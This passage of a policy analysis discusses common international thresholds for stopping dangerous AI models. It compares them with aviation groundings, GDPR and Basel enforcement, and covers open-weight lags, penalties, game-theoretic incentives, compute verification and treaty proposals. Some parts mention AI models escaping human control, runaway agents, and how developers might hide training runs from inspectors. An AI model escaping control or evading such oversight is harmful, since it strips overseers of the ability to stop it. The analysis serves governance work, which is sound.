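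As a model for abort thresholds, the framework provides a common procedure but no common limit. Gomez and colleagues deliberately let each jurisdiction vary the threshold values to suit its tolerance for risk. Each government also remains free to respond to an escalation under its own law, so one could shut a model down while another only sent experts.

### How aviation authorities ground aircraft

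Civil aviation combines a shared minimum standard with mutual recognition. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise one another's certificates of airworthiness if the standards behind them meet an international minimum. The authority in the manufacturer's country usually does most of the work of certifying a new aircraft type, and others rely on much of that work instead of repeating it. But each authority can ban the type from its own airspace.

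The Boeing 737 MAX put this arrangement under unusual strain. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certified the aircraft in 2017, and its European counterpart, EASA, accepted it soon afterwards. An automatic system on the MAX, called MCAS, could push the nose down if a single sensor gave a faulty reading. MCAS contributed to the Lion Air crash that killed 189 people in October 2018.

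That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the flaw could cause up to 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, a House of Representatives committee later disclosed. The FAA had reminded pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing 157 people.

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the second crash because of its similarities to the first. The UK and EASA followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA said it had found no basis for a grounding, but it ordered one on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the crash site strengthened the link between the two accidents. The authorities were responding to the same two crashes and differed mainly in how much proof they wanted. The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours did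 not settle their disagreement, because engineers use it to assess designs, and no authority had agreed to ground a type automatically when its record exceeded that limit.

The authorities diverged much more over letting the aircraft fly again. The FAA cleared it in November 2020. EASA carried out its own review and waited until January 2021. It let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and it temporarily banned some high-precision landings. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023, though trade tensions with the US may have contributed to the delay.

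Mutual recognition helped a flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX that the FAA had missed spread around the world. China and Europe could ground the aircraft without waiting for the FAA, which limited the damage. If a common abort threshold also relied on one institute's assessment, a mistake by that institute could clear a dangerous model in every market. This is a good reason to combine any mutual recognition with a floor that requires every authority to stop a model at the agreed limit but lets each act sooner.

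Agreement on restart conditions would help a developer more than agreement on when to stop. The main authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of one another, but their restart dates were more than two years apart. A generation of an AI developer's models might be obsolete by the time the last authority let it resume. A common rule could require authorities to accept the same repeat test as sufficient, but they would then have to give up the kind of independent review that EASA insisted on after the FAA's mistake.

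## Whether common thresholds would stop developers choosing lenient jurisdictions

Suppose the EU, the US and the UK have adopted the same abort threshold, under which each must stop any model that completes more than half of an agreed set of hacking exercises. It is tempting to conclude that developers would then have no lenient jurisdiction to choose. In Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), for example, the law student Aryan Sharma asserts that fragmented rules let companies exploit permissive jurisdictions, and proposes harmonisation and mutual recognition as remedies. Sharma names no AI developer that has done this. The conclusion needs at least five premises:

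1. Differences between stop rules affect where developers build or release their models.
2. The EU, the US and the UK between them cover the places where a company can build and sell a frontier model.
3. All three enforce the same text in the same way.
4. Ignoring a stop costs a developer more than obeying it.
5. The common limit is stricter than the one the most reluctant government would have chosen anyway.

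### The effect of stop rules on location

Nobody has documented a developer moving frontier training to escape a safety rule, and no government has yet set a fixed abort threshold. The idea that developers would move to lenient jurisdictions therefore rests mostly on incentives, because a long worldwide stop could cost a developer far more than ordinary compliance.

A common threshold would remove differences among the EU, the US and the UK, but it would also make all three stricter relative to the rest of the world. That might give a developer in San Francisco a reason to prefer Abu Dhabi that it doesn't have now.

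Crum argues that regulation can also attract developers. Companies cannot create enough trust in AI by themselves, so a regulator that vouches for their products can help them find customers. A hospital, for example, may well prefer a model that has passed a government test. But this offers little benefit to a developer whose best model has just failed the test.

### The Gulf states and China

Developers can already get computing power in the Gulf. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. A model trained there and sold in London would still face the common threshold if the rule applied to sales. A rule that applied only to training in Britain, Europe or the United States would not cover that model or any internal use of it in Abu Dhabi.

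The three governments could close most of this gap by applying the threshold to a developer's affiliates abroad, as Obernolte's bill would. The US also controls exports of the advanced American chips that such clusters need, so it could stop American developers from using the Gulf to avoid the threshold by making compliance a condition of the export licence.

Chinese developers don't have to move to avoid the threshold. The US has some influence over them too, because they rent computing power in other Asian countries. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, the Commerce Department has tightened its rules on such rentals, and Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. These restrictions can slow a developer down, but they don't make it stop at an agreed level of danger.

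Customers can also switch to models from other countries. An AI agent consists of a model and a "harness", the program that connects the model to its tools and memory. The law professor Thinh Nguyen told USA Today that a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code, and that if he lost access to every American model, he could connect his harness to a Chinese one. The three governments could ban companies on their territory from selling access to a Chinese model that exceeds the limit, but it would be much harder to stop people from using a model they can download.

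### How far behind downloadable models are

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Almost all the strongest ones are Chinese, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The article also cites a report that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter's customers may be unusually willing to try cheap models, so the share across all businesses could be much lower.

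Several researchers have measured how long it takes an open-weight model to match a closed model's score. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and the research organisation Epoch AI compare general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compare hacking ability.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
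|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (American) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leading models since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6 to 7 months |

The lag grows every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap. The essay *How far behind are open models* estimates that it is almost twice as large on private benchmarks.

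For a threshold based on hacking, six months seems a better guess than three for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If the three governments stopped a closed model in January, an open-weight model with similar abilities might appear around July. Governments could not recall it. AISI points out that developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release and that users can remove its safeguards.

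The lag might be longer after a stop, because part of it seems to depend on the closed models being on sale. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese laboratories improve their models by distillation, training them on the outputs of American ones, although several deny it. They could not distil a model that nobody outside its developer could use. Tom's Hardware gives an estimate of nine months for the lag if American companies prevent distillation.

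Six months could still be useful. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers get similar tools. A complete stop would deny defenders those models too. While Hugging Face was under attack in July, safeguards on closed models blocked its requests for help, so it used one of Zhipu's open-weight models. A stop order that let vetted defenders keep their access would allow them to use more of the preparation time.

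Where governments set the threshold also matters. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on users who had not yet received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Stopping a closed model at a level below what people can already download would achieve little. Governments would need to set the threshold above the best open-weight models and raise it as those improved, or accept that it would mostly inconvenience the companies that obeyed.

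American open-weight models are easier to deal with, because the authority can test Amazon's next model before the weights are released. This is its only chance, so the test has to be a condition of publication. The voluntary federal framework reportedly does not cover open models yet (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

### Ireland and the GDPR

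The GDPR has the same text in every EU country, but national authorities have enforced it very differently. When a company handles personal data across borders, the authority in the country of its main European establishment leads the case. For Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Other authorities can object to the lead authority's draft decisions, and the European Data Protection Board, where all the authorities sit, settles disputes.

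In a case about WhatsApp's privacy notices, the Irish authority proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. The fine rose to €225 million after the Board intervened. In 2022 the Irish authority proposed suspending Meta's data transfers to the US without fining the company. The Board insisted on a fine, and in 2023 the authority fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest penalty under the GDPR at the time. Complaints filed about Facebook and Instagram in May 2018, when the law took effect, took more than four years to decide.

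Companies can also change which authority leads. In January 2019 the French authority was able to fine Google €50 million because Google's Irish office did not yet have decision-making power over the data processing involved. The following day Google Ireland became formally responsible for European users' data, which made the Irish authority the lead regulator for later cases. Google had announced the change beforehand and already ran much of its European business from Ireland, so we shouldn't assume it was looking for a softer regulator. But a company that did want one could have made the same change through paperwork.

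The GDPR is vulnerable to companies choosing a lenient jurisdiction because one authority acts for all the others. The AI Act avoids this inside the EU by giving the Commission the enforcement powers over general-purpose models. A common abort threshold would also avoid it for sales if the EU, US and UK authorities each tested and stopped models in their own markets, because a lax American authority could not keep a model on sale in the EU.

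The home authority is often the only one that can act on training and internal use, and for most frontier developers that authority is American. If it interpreted the threshold loosely, the EU and the UK would have no body like the European Data Protection Board to overrule it. Under mutual recognition, the same problem would apply to sales.

### National departures from the Basel rules

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets minimum standards for bank capital, the money of their own that banks need to absorb losses. The standards are not binding law, so each member writes them into its own rules. In December 2014 the Committee's reviewers judged the American rules "largely compliant" and the EU's "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. One reason was that the EU had exempted banks from holding capital against certain risks on derivatives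 with corporate customers, an exemption it kept after the review.

The same rule can also give different results when companies do the measuring. In 2013 the Committee published a study in which 32 large banks used their own models to assess the same hypothetical loans. Their estimates differed so much that a bank with a capital ratio of 10% might have reported anything from about 8% to 12%, depending on whose model it used, though most banks were closer together than this. An AI developer that chose its own testing tools would have similar freedom, and probably more, since banks have decades of records on loan defaults.

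Members have also put off rules they had agreed. In January 2025 the UK postponed most of the final part of the Basel III package to 2027, saying it wanted to see what the US would do. Later that year, the EU postponed the part on trading risks to the same date for similar reasons. Both worried that starting first would put their own banks at a disadvantage. Governments could likewise agree to the same abort threshold and then wait for one another to apply it.

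Both regimes have had some success. Ireland eventually imposed large fines, and big banks hold much more capital than they did before the 2008 financial crisis. But the two cases suggest that a common text narrows the differences between jurisdictions and still leaves enough of them for companies to exploit.

### What defying a stop would cost

A company that earned $50 billion a year from one model would take in about $137 million a day. Lieu's Kill Switch bill would fine it at most $20 million for each day it defied a stop order, about 15% of its daily revenue. If it kept the model running for 90 days, it would take in $12.3 billion and pay no more than $1.8 billion in fines.

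Revenue overstates the gain from defiance because running the model costs money. If those costs took half the revenue, defiance would bring in about $68 million a day, and the maximum fine would be 29% of that. The maximum fine alone would outweigh the gain only if the company kept less than about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue after these costs. The fine might also be below the maximum, since the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to hold a hearing first and consider good-faith efforts to comply.

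The daily maximum in Obernolte's bill is half as high, at about 7% of revenue. A U.S. Senate bill on evaluating advanced AI instead sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day for developers who break its rules. That is 0.7% of this company's revenue, though a court or agency could presumably impose a larger fine.

In the EU, the maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of worldwide sales. But the Commission can restrict a model only in Europe, so it is somewhat fairer to compare the fine with European sales. If a fifth of the company's revenue came from Europe, the fine would equal about 55 days of sales there. That might deter the company from ignoring a restriction for a month, but not for a year.

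If fines were the only penalty, defying a stop order would be profitable in most of these cases. Companies obey mainly because governments can take other action against them.

One option is to go to court. Under Lieu's bill, the Secretary could ask the Attorney General to sue for "appropriate relief", which could include an injunction ordering the company to stop. A company that ignores the order is in contempt of court, and a judge can keep raising the fines or jail the people responsible until it obeys. Obernolte's bill adds prison sentences for wilful violations. The prospect of ten years in prison may deter an executive who would be willing to spend $20 million a day of shareholders' money.

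Governments can also exclude the company from the market. Most of its revenue probably depends on businesses such as cloud providers, corporate customers and the banks that process its payments, and these have little reason to break the law for it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models. An excluded company loses all its sales in that market for as long as the exclusion lasts, so the penalty grows with the company, unlike a fixed daily fine.

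Finally, a government can take control of the computers. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told USA Today that stopping an AI system in a single data centre could be "trivially easy", because someone could cut the power or block the internet connection. A government can do this without the developer's cooperation, but only on its own territory. Most frontier models run in the US, so the EU and the UK would have to rely more on market exclusion.

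Vermeer adds that using a kill switch may not be rational for the people in charge of it if they are not liable for the damage when they fail to use it. Liability could matter more than any of the fines. If running the model for 90 days carried a 5% chance of causing $200 billion in damage, and the company had to pay for it, the expected cost would be $10 billion, more than five times the maximum fine under Lieu's bill for the same period. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability deters less as the possible damage grows.

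The premise is therefore fairly reliable for the US and for any developer that depends on European customers. It is weakest for a company that runs its model outside the EU, the US and the UK and earns little in those markets.

### Agreeing on a weak limit

Suppose that, if each set its own threshold, the EU would stop models that complete 30% of the hacking exercises, the UK 40% and the US 60%. If all three must agree on one threshold and each has a veto, the US can refuse anything below 60%. A common threshold of 60% would leave developers no reason to prefer one of the three, but only by making the EU and the UK as lenient as the US.

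If the governments instead agreed on a floor at 60%, the EU and the UK could keep their stricter limits, and developers would face the same choice between jurisdictions as before. The agreement would still stop the US from raising its limit to 80% later, which could be valuable if governments were competing for investment.

A reluctant government can sometimes be pressed into accepting a common standard. In January 1987 the US and the UK agreed on a common capital standard for banks, and banks from other countries might have had to meet it in New York and London. Japan, whose banks held relatively little capital by that measure, joined the first Basel agreement the following year. In return, it won a concession that let banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on shares they held towards the requirement. This helped Japanese banks while the stock market was booming and hurt them when it crashed.

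A similar bargain over AI would probably have exceptions too. It would also be harder to reach, because the US was one of the two countries pushing for the banking standard, but on AI it has the most developers and, at the federal level, the lightest rules. The EU and the UK could threaten to exclude American models, but they would lose the use of those models if they carried out the threat.

### Relying on market-based rules alone

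Some of these difficulties arise only because the three governments are trying to agree. The EU AI Act already applies to anyone who sells a model in Europe, wherever the developer is based, so the EU could adopt an abort threshold next year without waiting for the US, and could set a stricter limit than the US would accept. If the only aim is to keep dangerous models off the European market, it seems a common threshold would add little.

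The argument is less convincing if the aim is to stop a dangerous model from running anywhere. A local stop leaves the model running elsewhere, and a worldwide stop may drive the developer out of the market.

In the earlier invented example, a developer earned €48 billion from a model, €10 billion of it in one jurisdiction. The certainty of a temporary worldwide stop costing €12 billion was enough to make it leave that jurisdiction. Now suppose that three jurisdictions accounting for €36 billion of its sales would all order the same stop. The developer would stay, because leaving all three would cost €36.3 billion, including the cost of moving, while staying would cost €13 billion, including €1 billion for compliance.

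A permanent worldwide stop would cost the full €48 billion. The developer would leave if it thought the chance of such a stop was above 19% when facing one jurisdiction, or above about 74% when facing all three. Worldwide stops are much easier to enforce when the jurisdictions act together, which seems a better reason for a common threshold than the fear that laboratories will move.

### Letting the rules differ

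Another objection is that nobody yet knows what the right threshold is. Crum draws on "experimentalist governance", a theory by the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin of how governments can deal with a shared problem when they are very uncertain which measures work. Each government keeps its own priorities and instruments, watches what the others do and what results they get, and copies selectively. Over time, the rules may converge on whatever has proved effective, or stay different where circumstances differ.

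If the EU set its abort threshold at 30% and the US set its at 60%, they could compare how often each stopped a model that later looked harmless and how many dangerous models each missed. If both adopted 50%, they would have less to compare and might make the same mistake.

But letting countries set different limits is a useful experiment only if others can learn from a failure before it harms them. They can do so if a model in a lenient country causes a moderate number of thefts. If the model helps someone start an epidemic, however, the disease can spread to every country, including those that chose a stricter limit. Experiments are also more informative when there are many cases to compare, and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

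Governments could combine the two approaches by agreeing to stop models above a high limit, where a mistake might be catastrophic, and experimenting freely below it. Crum treats experimentalism and the Brussels effect as points on a spectrum, so he might not object to combining them.

### When a weak rule makes things worse

A weak common threshold might make AI less safe. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, makes this argument about Lieu's bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He warns of a "lowest common denominator" standard that companies try to meet instead of exceed, producing "a sort of false baseline of safety" when they might otherwise have competed to be safer.

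Common legal thresholds could weaken voluntary safety efforts, because a company that passes a government test has a ready answer to critics and perhaps a defence in court. But voluntary efforts are not robust enough for this to be a strong argument against legal thresholds. Developers have made their promises conditional on what their rivals do, and a legal minimum would meet at least part of that condition.

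*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives a more precise account of how a weak rule can reduce safety. In its model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system with some level of safety, and a second company adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Both pay for the safety they add, and they share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer, the second company, or both.

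In a simple version with invented figures, let b be the safety that the developer builds in and s the safety of the finished product. Each company receives half of the revenue, which is 2s, and pays the square of the safety it adds:

developer's profit = s − b²

adapting company's profit = s − (s − b)²

Without regulation, each company does best by adding 0.5. The finished product then has a safety level of 1, and each company makes 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

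Now the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.9, but sets no minimum for the developer. This rule reduces the product's safety from 1 to 0.9, because the developer can add nothing and leave the adapting company to reach 0.9 alone. The developer's profit rises to 0.9. The adapting company makes only 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, which is still better than leaving the business.

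If the regulator instead requires at least 0.6 from the developer and 1.2 from the finished product, each company adds 0.6 and makes 1.2 − 0.36 = 0.84. The product is safer and both companies are better off than without regulation. Neither would have risked investing this much if the other had been free to do less.

Laufer and colleagues' finding that weak rules can reduce safety applies only to rules placed solely on the downstream companies that adapt a model. In one of their examples, with three such companies, a minimum safety standard for the developer alone slightly improved safety in all three products. An abort threshold would normally apply to the developer, so the finding is a poor argument against even a weak threshold.

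It would be a much better argument against an agreement that exempted developers and left safety to the banks, hospitals and software companies that use their AI systems. A government that already relies on sectoral regulators, as the UK does, might find such an agreement attractive. The model also has a single regulator and no option to move abroad, so we cannot use it to judge whether a weak common threshold would reduce arbitrage.

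### The forms of arbitrage that would remain

How much a common threshold would achieve depends on the form of arbitrage and on the details of the agreement:

| What the developer does | Effect of a common threshold | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Launches in whichever of the three has the highest stop limit | Removed | Identical limits and tests; a floor only caps the difference |
| Moves a laboratory between the three to escape a stop on training | Mostly removed | Similar enforcement in each |
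| Leaves one of the three markets to avoid a worldwide stop | Reduced | The other two would order the same stop |
| Moves a legal entity to get a softer regulator | Reduced | No mutual recognition of clearances |
| Trains in a fourth country | Reduced | The rule covers affiliates abroad |
| Keeps a dangerous model for internal use | Untouched, unless the rule covers internal use | Inspectors can find out about it |
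| Stays just below the size at which the law applies | Untouched | The law has a fixed scope threshold |

Chinese developers are not in the table because they are not choosing a jurisdiction. The common threshold would not bind them at home, and people in the EU, the US and the UK could still download their models.

Common thresholds would also miss the cases with the best evidence. Most products that companies have delayed or withheld in Europe ran into data protection law. A model could pass every hacking test in all three jurisdictions and still reach Europeans months late because its developer wanted to avoid a dispute with the Irish data protection regulator over its training data.

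## Obstacles to an agreement between governments

A common threshold would make a worldwide stop easier to enforce, but governments have not agreed on one for even a single hazard. Some of their reasons are good, though most have at least a partial answer.

### The fear of stopping alone

A government can want every country to stop building AI models that might escape human control and still refuse to stop first. Suppose two states, A and B, are each building such a model. In the invented payoffs below, higher numbers are better and A's payoff is listed first.

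| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states do best if both stop, because neither then faces the danger. If only one stops, the other wins the race with a model it may not control. The state that stopped is exposed to the danger from that model and has lost its position in the race.

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. If government A thinks government B will stop with probability q, stopping is worth 4q to A and continuing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so A should stop only if q is above two-thirds. Two governments that both want to stop may therefore both continue if each is only 60% sure that the other will stop.

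Inspections can make stopping less risky. Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a secret programme early enough for the other state to resume its own, in which case both states get 2. Stopping alone is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 instead of 0, and continuing alone is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 instead of 3. State A should now stop if it thinks there is more than an 18% chance that state B will.

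A government that cares more about winning may value continuing alone at 5, compared with 4 for a joint stop. It would then continue whatever it expected the other state to do, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and assurances from the other state would not change its decision. The same inspections would cut the value of continuing alone to 2.6, and the government would then need to be only 22% confident that the other state would stop. Verification can therefore make stopping worthwhile even for governments that would otherwise cheat.

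The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. The United States had renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, largely because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. Stopping alone is fairly easy for a government that doesn't think it is giving up much, but few governments see frontier AI that way.

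A state that is far ahead can pause for a while without losing its lead. This may be why Amodei wants both to slow AI development and to curb chip sales to China. Hindustan Times' *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* criticises this combination as effectively freezing the dominance of a handful of companies. A bigger American lead would make a pause safer for the US, but Chinese officials could reasonably see an offer to stop at that point as a request to stay in second place.

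### The American position

The Trump administration has mostly treated AI development as a race that the US has to win. The US and the UK declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. That September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected centralised international control of AI. A year later, Trump wrote in a post that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

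According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes the belief that a country becomes safer by removing safety rules that might slow it down. He argues that technical leads are too short to justify removing them, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules often help innovation, and that weakly regulated AI gives adversaries tools for information warfare and, later, for biological weapons.

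The point about short leads fits the evidence on open-weight models, which trail closed ones by months. It would be less persuasive if AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, because a four-month lead could then matter much more than it does now. The point about adversaries seems stronger, because thieves can steal an American model and criminals can misuse it, so its lack of safeguards may hurt Americans first. That is a reason for the US to regulate its own developers, which it could do without an agreement with China.

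The administration's domestic answer is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with six companies. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent committee of each board meet by the January date to review compliance. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and that the controls will cover areas such as cyber and biological security.

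External audits are an improvement on self-assessment, but the companies hire the auditors and write the minimum standards, and the White House has not said that any audit result would oblige a company to stop. The accord could still be useful, because if six developers used similar controls and audits, Congress would have a set of existing practices to turn into law.

### What the US and China have agreed

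An agreement limited to the EU, the US and the UK would leave American officials worried about China, so US talks with China affect what the US will accept from Europe. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments discussed AI in September while Trump publicly rejected guardrails. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese State Council confirmed both the next day but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

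Bessent described more practical aims on 10 November, when he said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would be the most useful part of the dialogue for a common threshold, which depends on comparable tests.

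Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain always under human control, according to the Chinese state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent reported an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions using AI, and that AI should not take major military action autonomously. This understanding is broader than Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

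The following day Trump said he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". He gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His tone had changed from two months earlier, when he dismissed all guardrails other than himself.

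By 4 December the dialogue had produced an agreed incident channel, an unmonitored understanding about weapons and a promise to negotiate. The channel is useful because it could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI agents for a deliberate attack, but it does not establish when either government should stop a model. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

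### Checking that developers have stopped

Inspectors can check physical things most easily. Nearly all the most advanced AI chips come from a few factories, most of them run by the Taiwanese company TSMC, so governments could in principle keep a register of who has them. Satellites can see large data centres, and electricity companies know how much power they use.

A government would find it hard to hide a site used for a very large training run. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in a long run, so training a model with 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 of these chips would take about 29 days. With cooling and other equipment, the site would draw roughly 140 megawatts, enough for a small city.

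A developer could instead spread the run over ten sites with 10,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 14 megawatts and look like an ordinary commercial data centre. Splitting a run slows it down, because the sites have to exchange a lot of data, but it makes satellite images much less useful. A lower limit is also harder to police from the outside, because a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 1,000 chips for the same 29 days and draws about 1.4 megawatts.

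Inspectors would therefore need physical access, and the record of the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests that this should extend beyond the sites a government declares. The agency was inspecting Iraq's declared nuclear facilities in the 1980s while Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency drew up an additional protocol that gives its inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

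Inspectors with full access to a data centre may still be unable to tell what the chips are doing. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which can look a lot like serving customers. Internal use is even harder to check because it needs no new training run. According to the *Hindustan Times* piece, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach struggled to get the full dataset from OpenAI and could not query the model involved, even though the company had agreed to their involvement. Inspectors from a rival state could expect less help.

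Algorithmic progress makes a fixed compute limit less strict over time, because developers learn to do more with the same chips. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much in four years as a run of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP does today.

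Verification could still work. In the example with two states, inspectors who caught 80% of secret programmes were enough, and a combination of chip records, power data, site visits and whistleblowers might come close to that rate for very large training runs. It would probably be much worse at detecting internal use and small experiments.

### Two treaty designs

Two groups of researchers have proposed treaties that deal with these problems in nearly opposite ways. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty that would use compute only to identify which developers need close oversight. An international network of AI safety institutes would audit the most compute-intensive models, along with their developers' security and governance. The institutes could pause development if they judged the risks unacceptable.

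*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement that would rely much less on judgement. A coalition led by the US and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The lower figure is a thousandth of the EU's scope threshold. People could keep using existing AI applications, but developers could not train another model of today's size until they could do so without the risks of superintelligence.

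To enforce the cap, governments would track AI chips and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of full speed would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a developer could do little with a cluster just below that limit. The agreement would also ban research that makes AI more efficient, because efficiency gains would let developers slowly get round the cap. Enforcing this ban would mean monitoring what specialists work on, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

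The conditional treaty is better suited to algorithmic progress, because the institutes examine the model and not just the compute behind it. It also lets development of harmless models continue. But it needs institutes that governments trust and fund. The international network of institutes does not include China, and the Associated Press puts the American institute's budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's. If two institutes disagreed about a model, the treaty would need a way to settle the dispute, which the developer would have a strong incentive to prolong.

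The compute cap avoids that argument, since anyone who can count operations can apply it. But it sets the same limit for a model that designs drugs as for one that designs weapons. It would also require the US to give up much more than countries that have no frontier developers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and that new methods of developing AI could make the agreement less effective.

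A compute cap may still have some use as a fallback. Governments could sign the conditional treaty and agree in advance on a cap that would apply if the institutes lost access to the models or could no longer tell whether the models were safe.

### Secrecy and dependence on foreign models

Governments may also resist an agreement because they do not want to reveal what they know to one another. Sharing the classified American benchmark, for instance, would show which hacking abilities US security agencies worry about. The US could keep that benchmark for its own use and agree on a separate, simpler test with its allies. That test would reveal less, but it would probably also be worse.

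Military systems are harder to accommodate. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the EU, the UK and the US all signed in September 2024, requires each country to consider banning certain uses but leaves the decision to that country. It also excludes national defence. An abort threshold with the same exclusion would have a large gap, because an army and an office can use the same model weights. Governments could narrow the gap by applying the threshold to the developer's training run, whoever the eventual customer is, and exempting only models trained in government facilities, but armed forces would probably object to that too.

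A state that depends on foreign models may be unable to examine them. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK's institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The state may also lose access to the models without warning, as European customers did in June. A foreign government that shut down a model overnight for safety reasons could cause serious harm in a country whose hospitals or banks ran on it.

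Trump's latest plan would increase this dependence. He told reporters in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the US. If he carries this out, the American government will find it easier to inspect and stop these companies' models, and European governments will have even less control over them.

The best way to limit the danger of a sudden shutdown is to test models before release, when no hospital relies on them. For models already in use, an agreement could let essential services keep an older version or give them time to switch. A government could also require these services to have a second model supplier, as banks already do for some other services they buy.

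Leaving models running can also interrupt services. In late November, a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. More AI-assisted attacks were reported that month than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Investigators have not established who attacked the department. Without knowing which model the attackers used, nobody can say whether an abort threshold would have helped.

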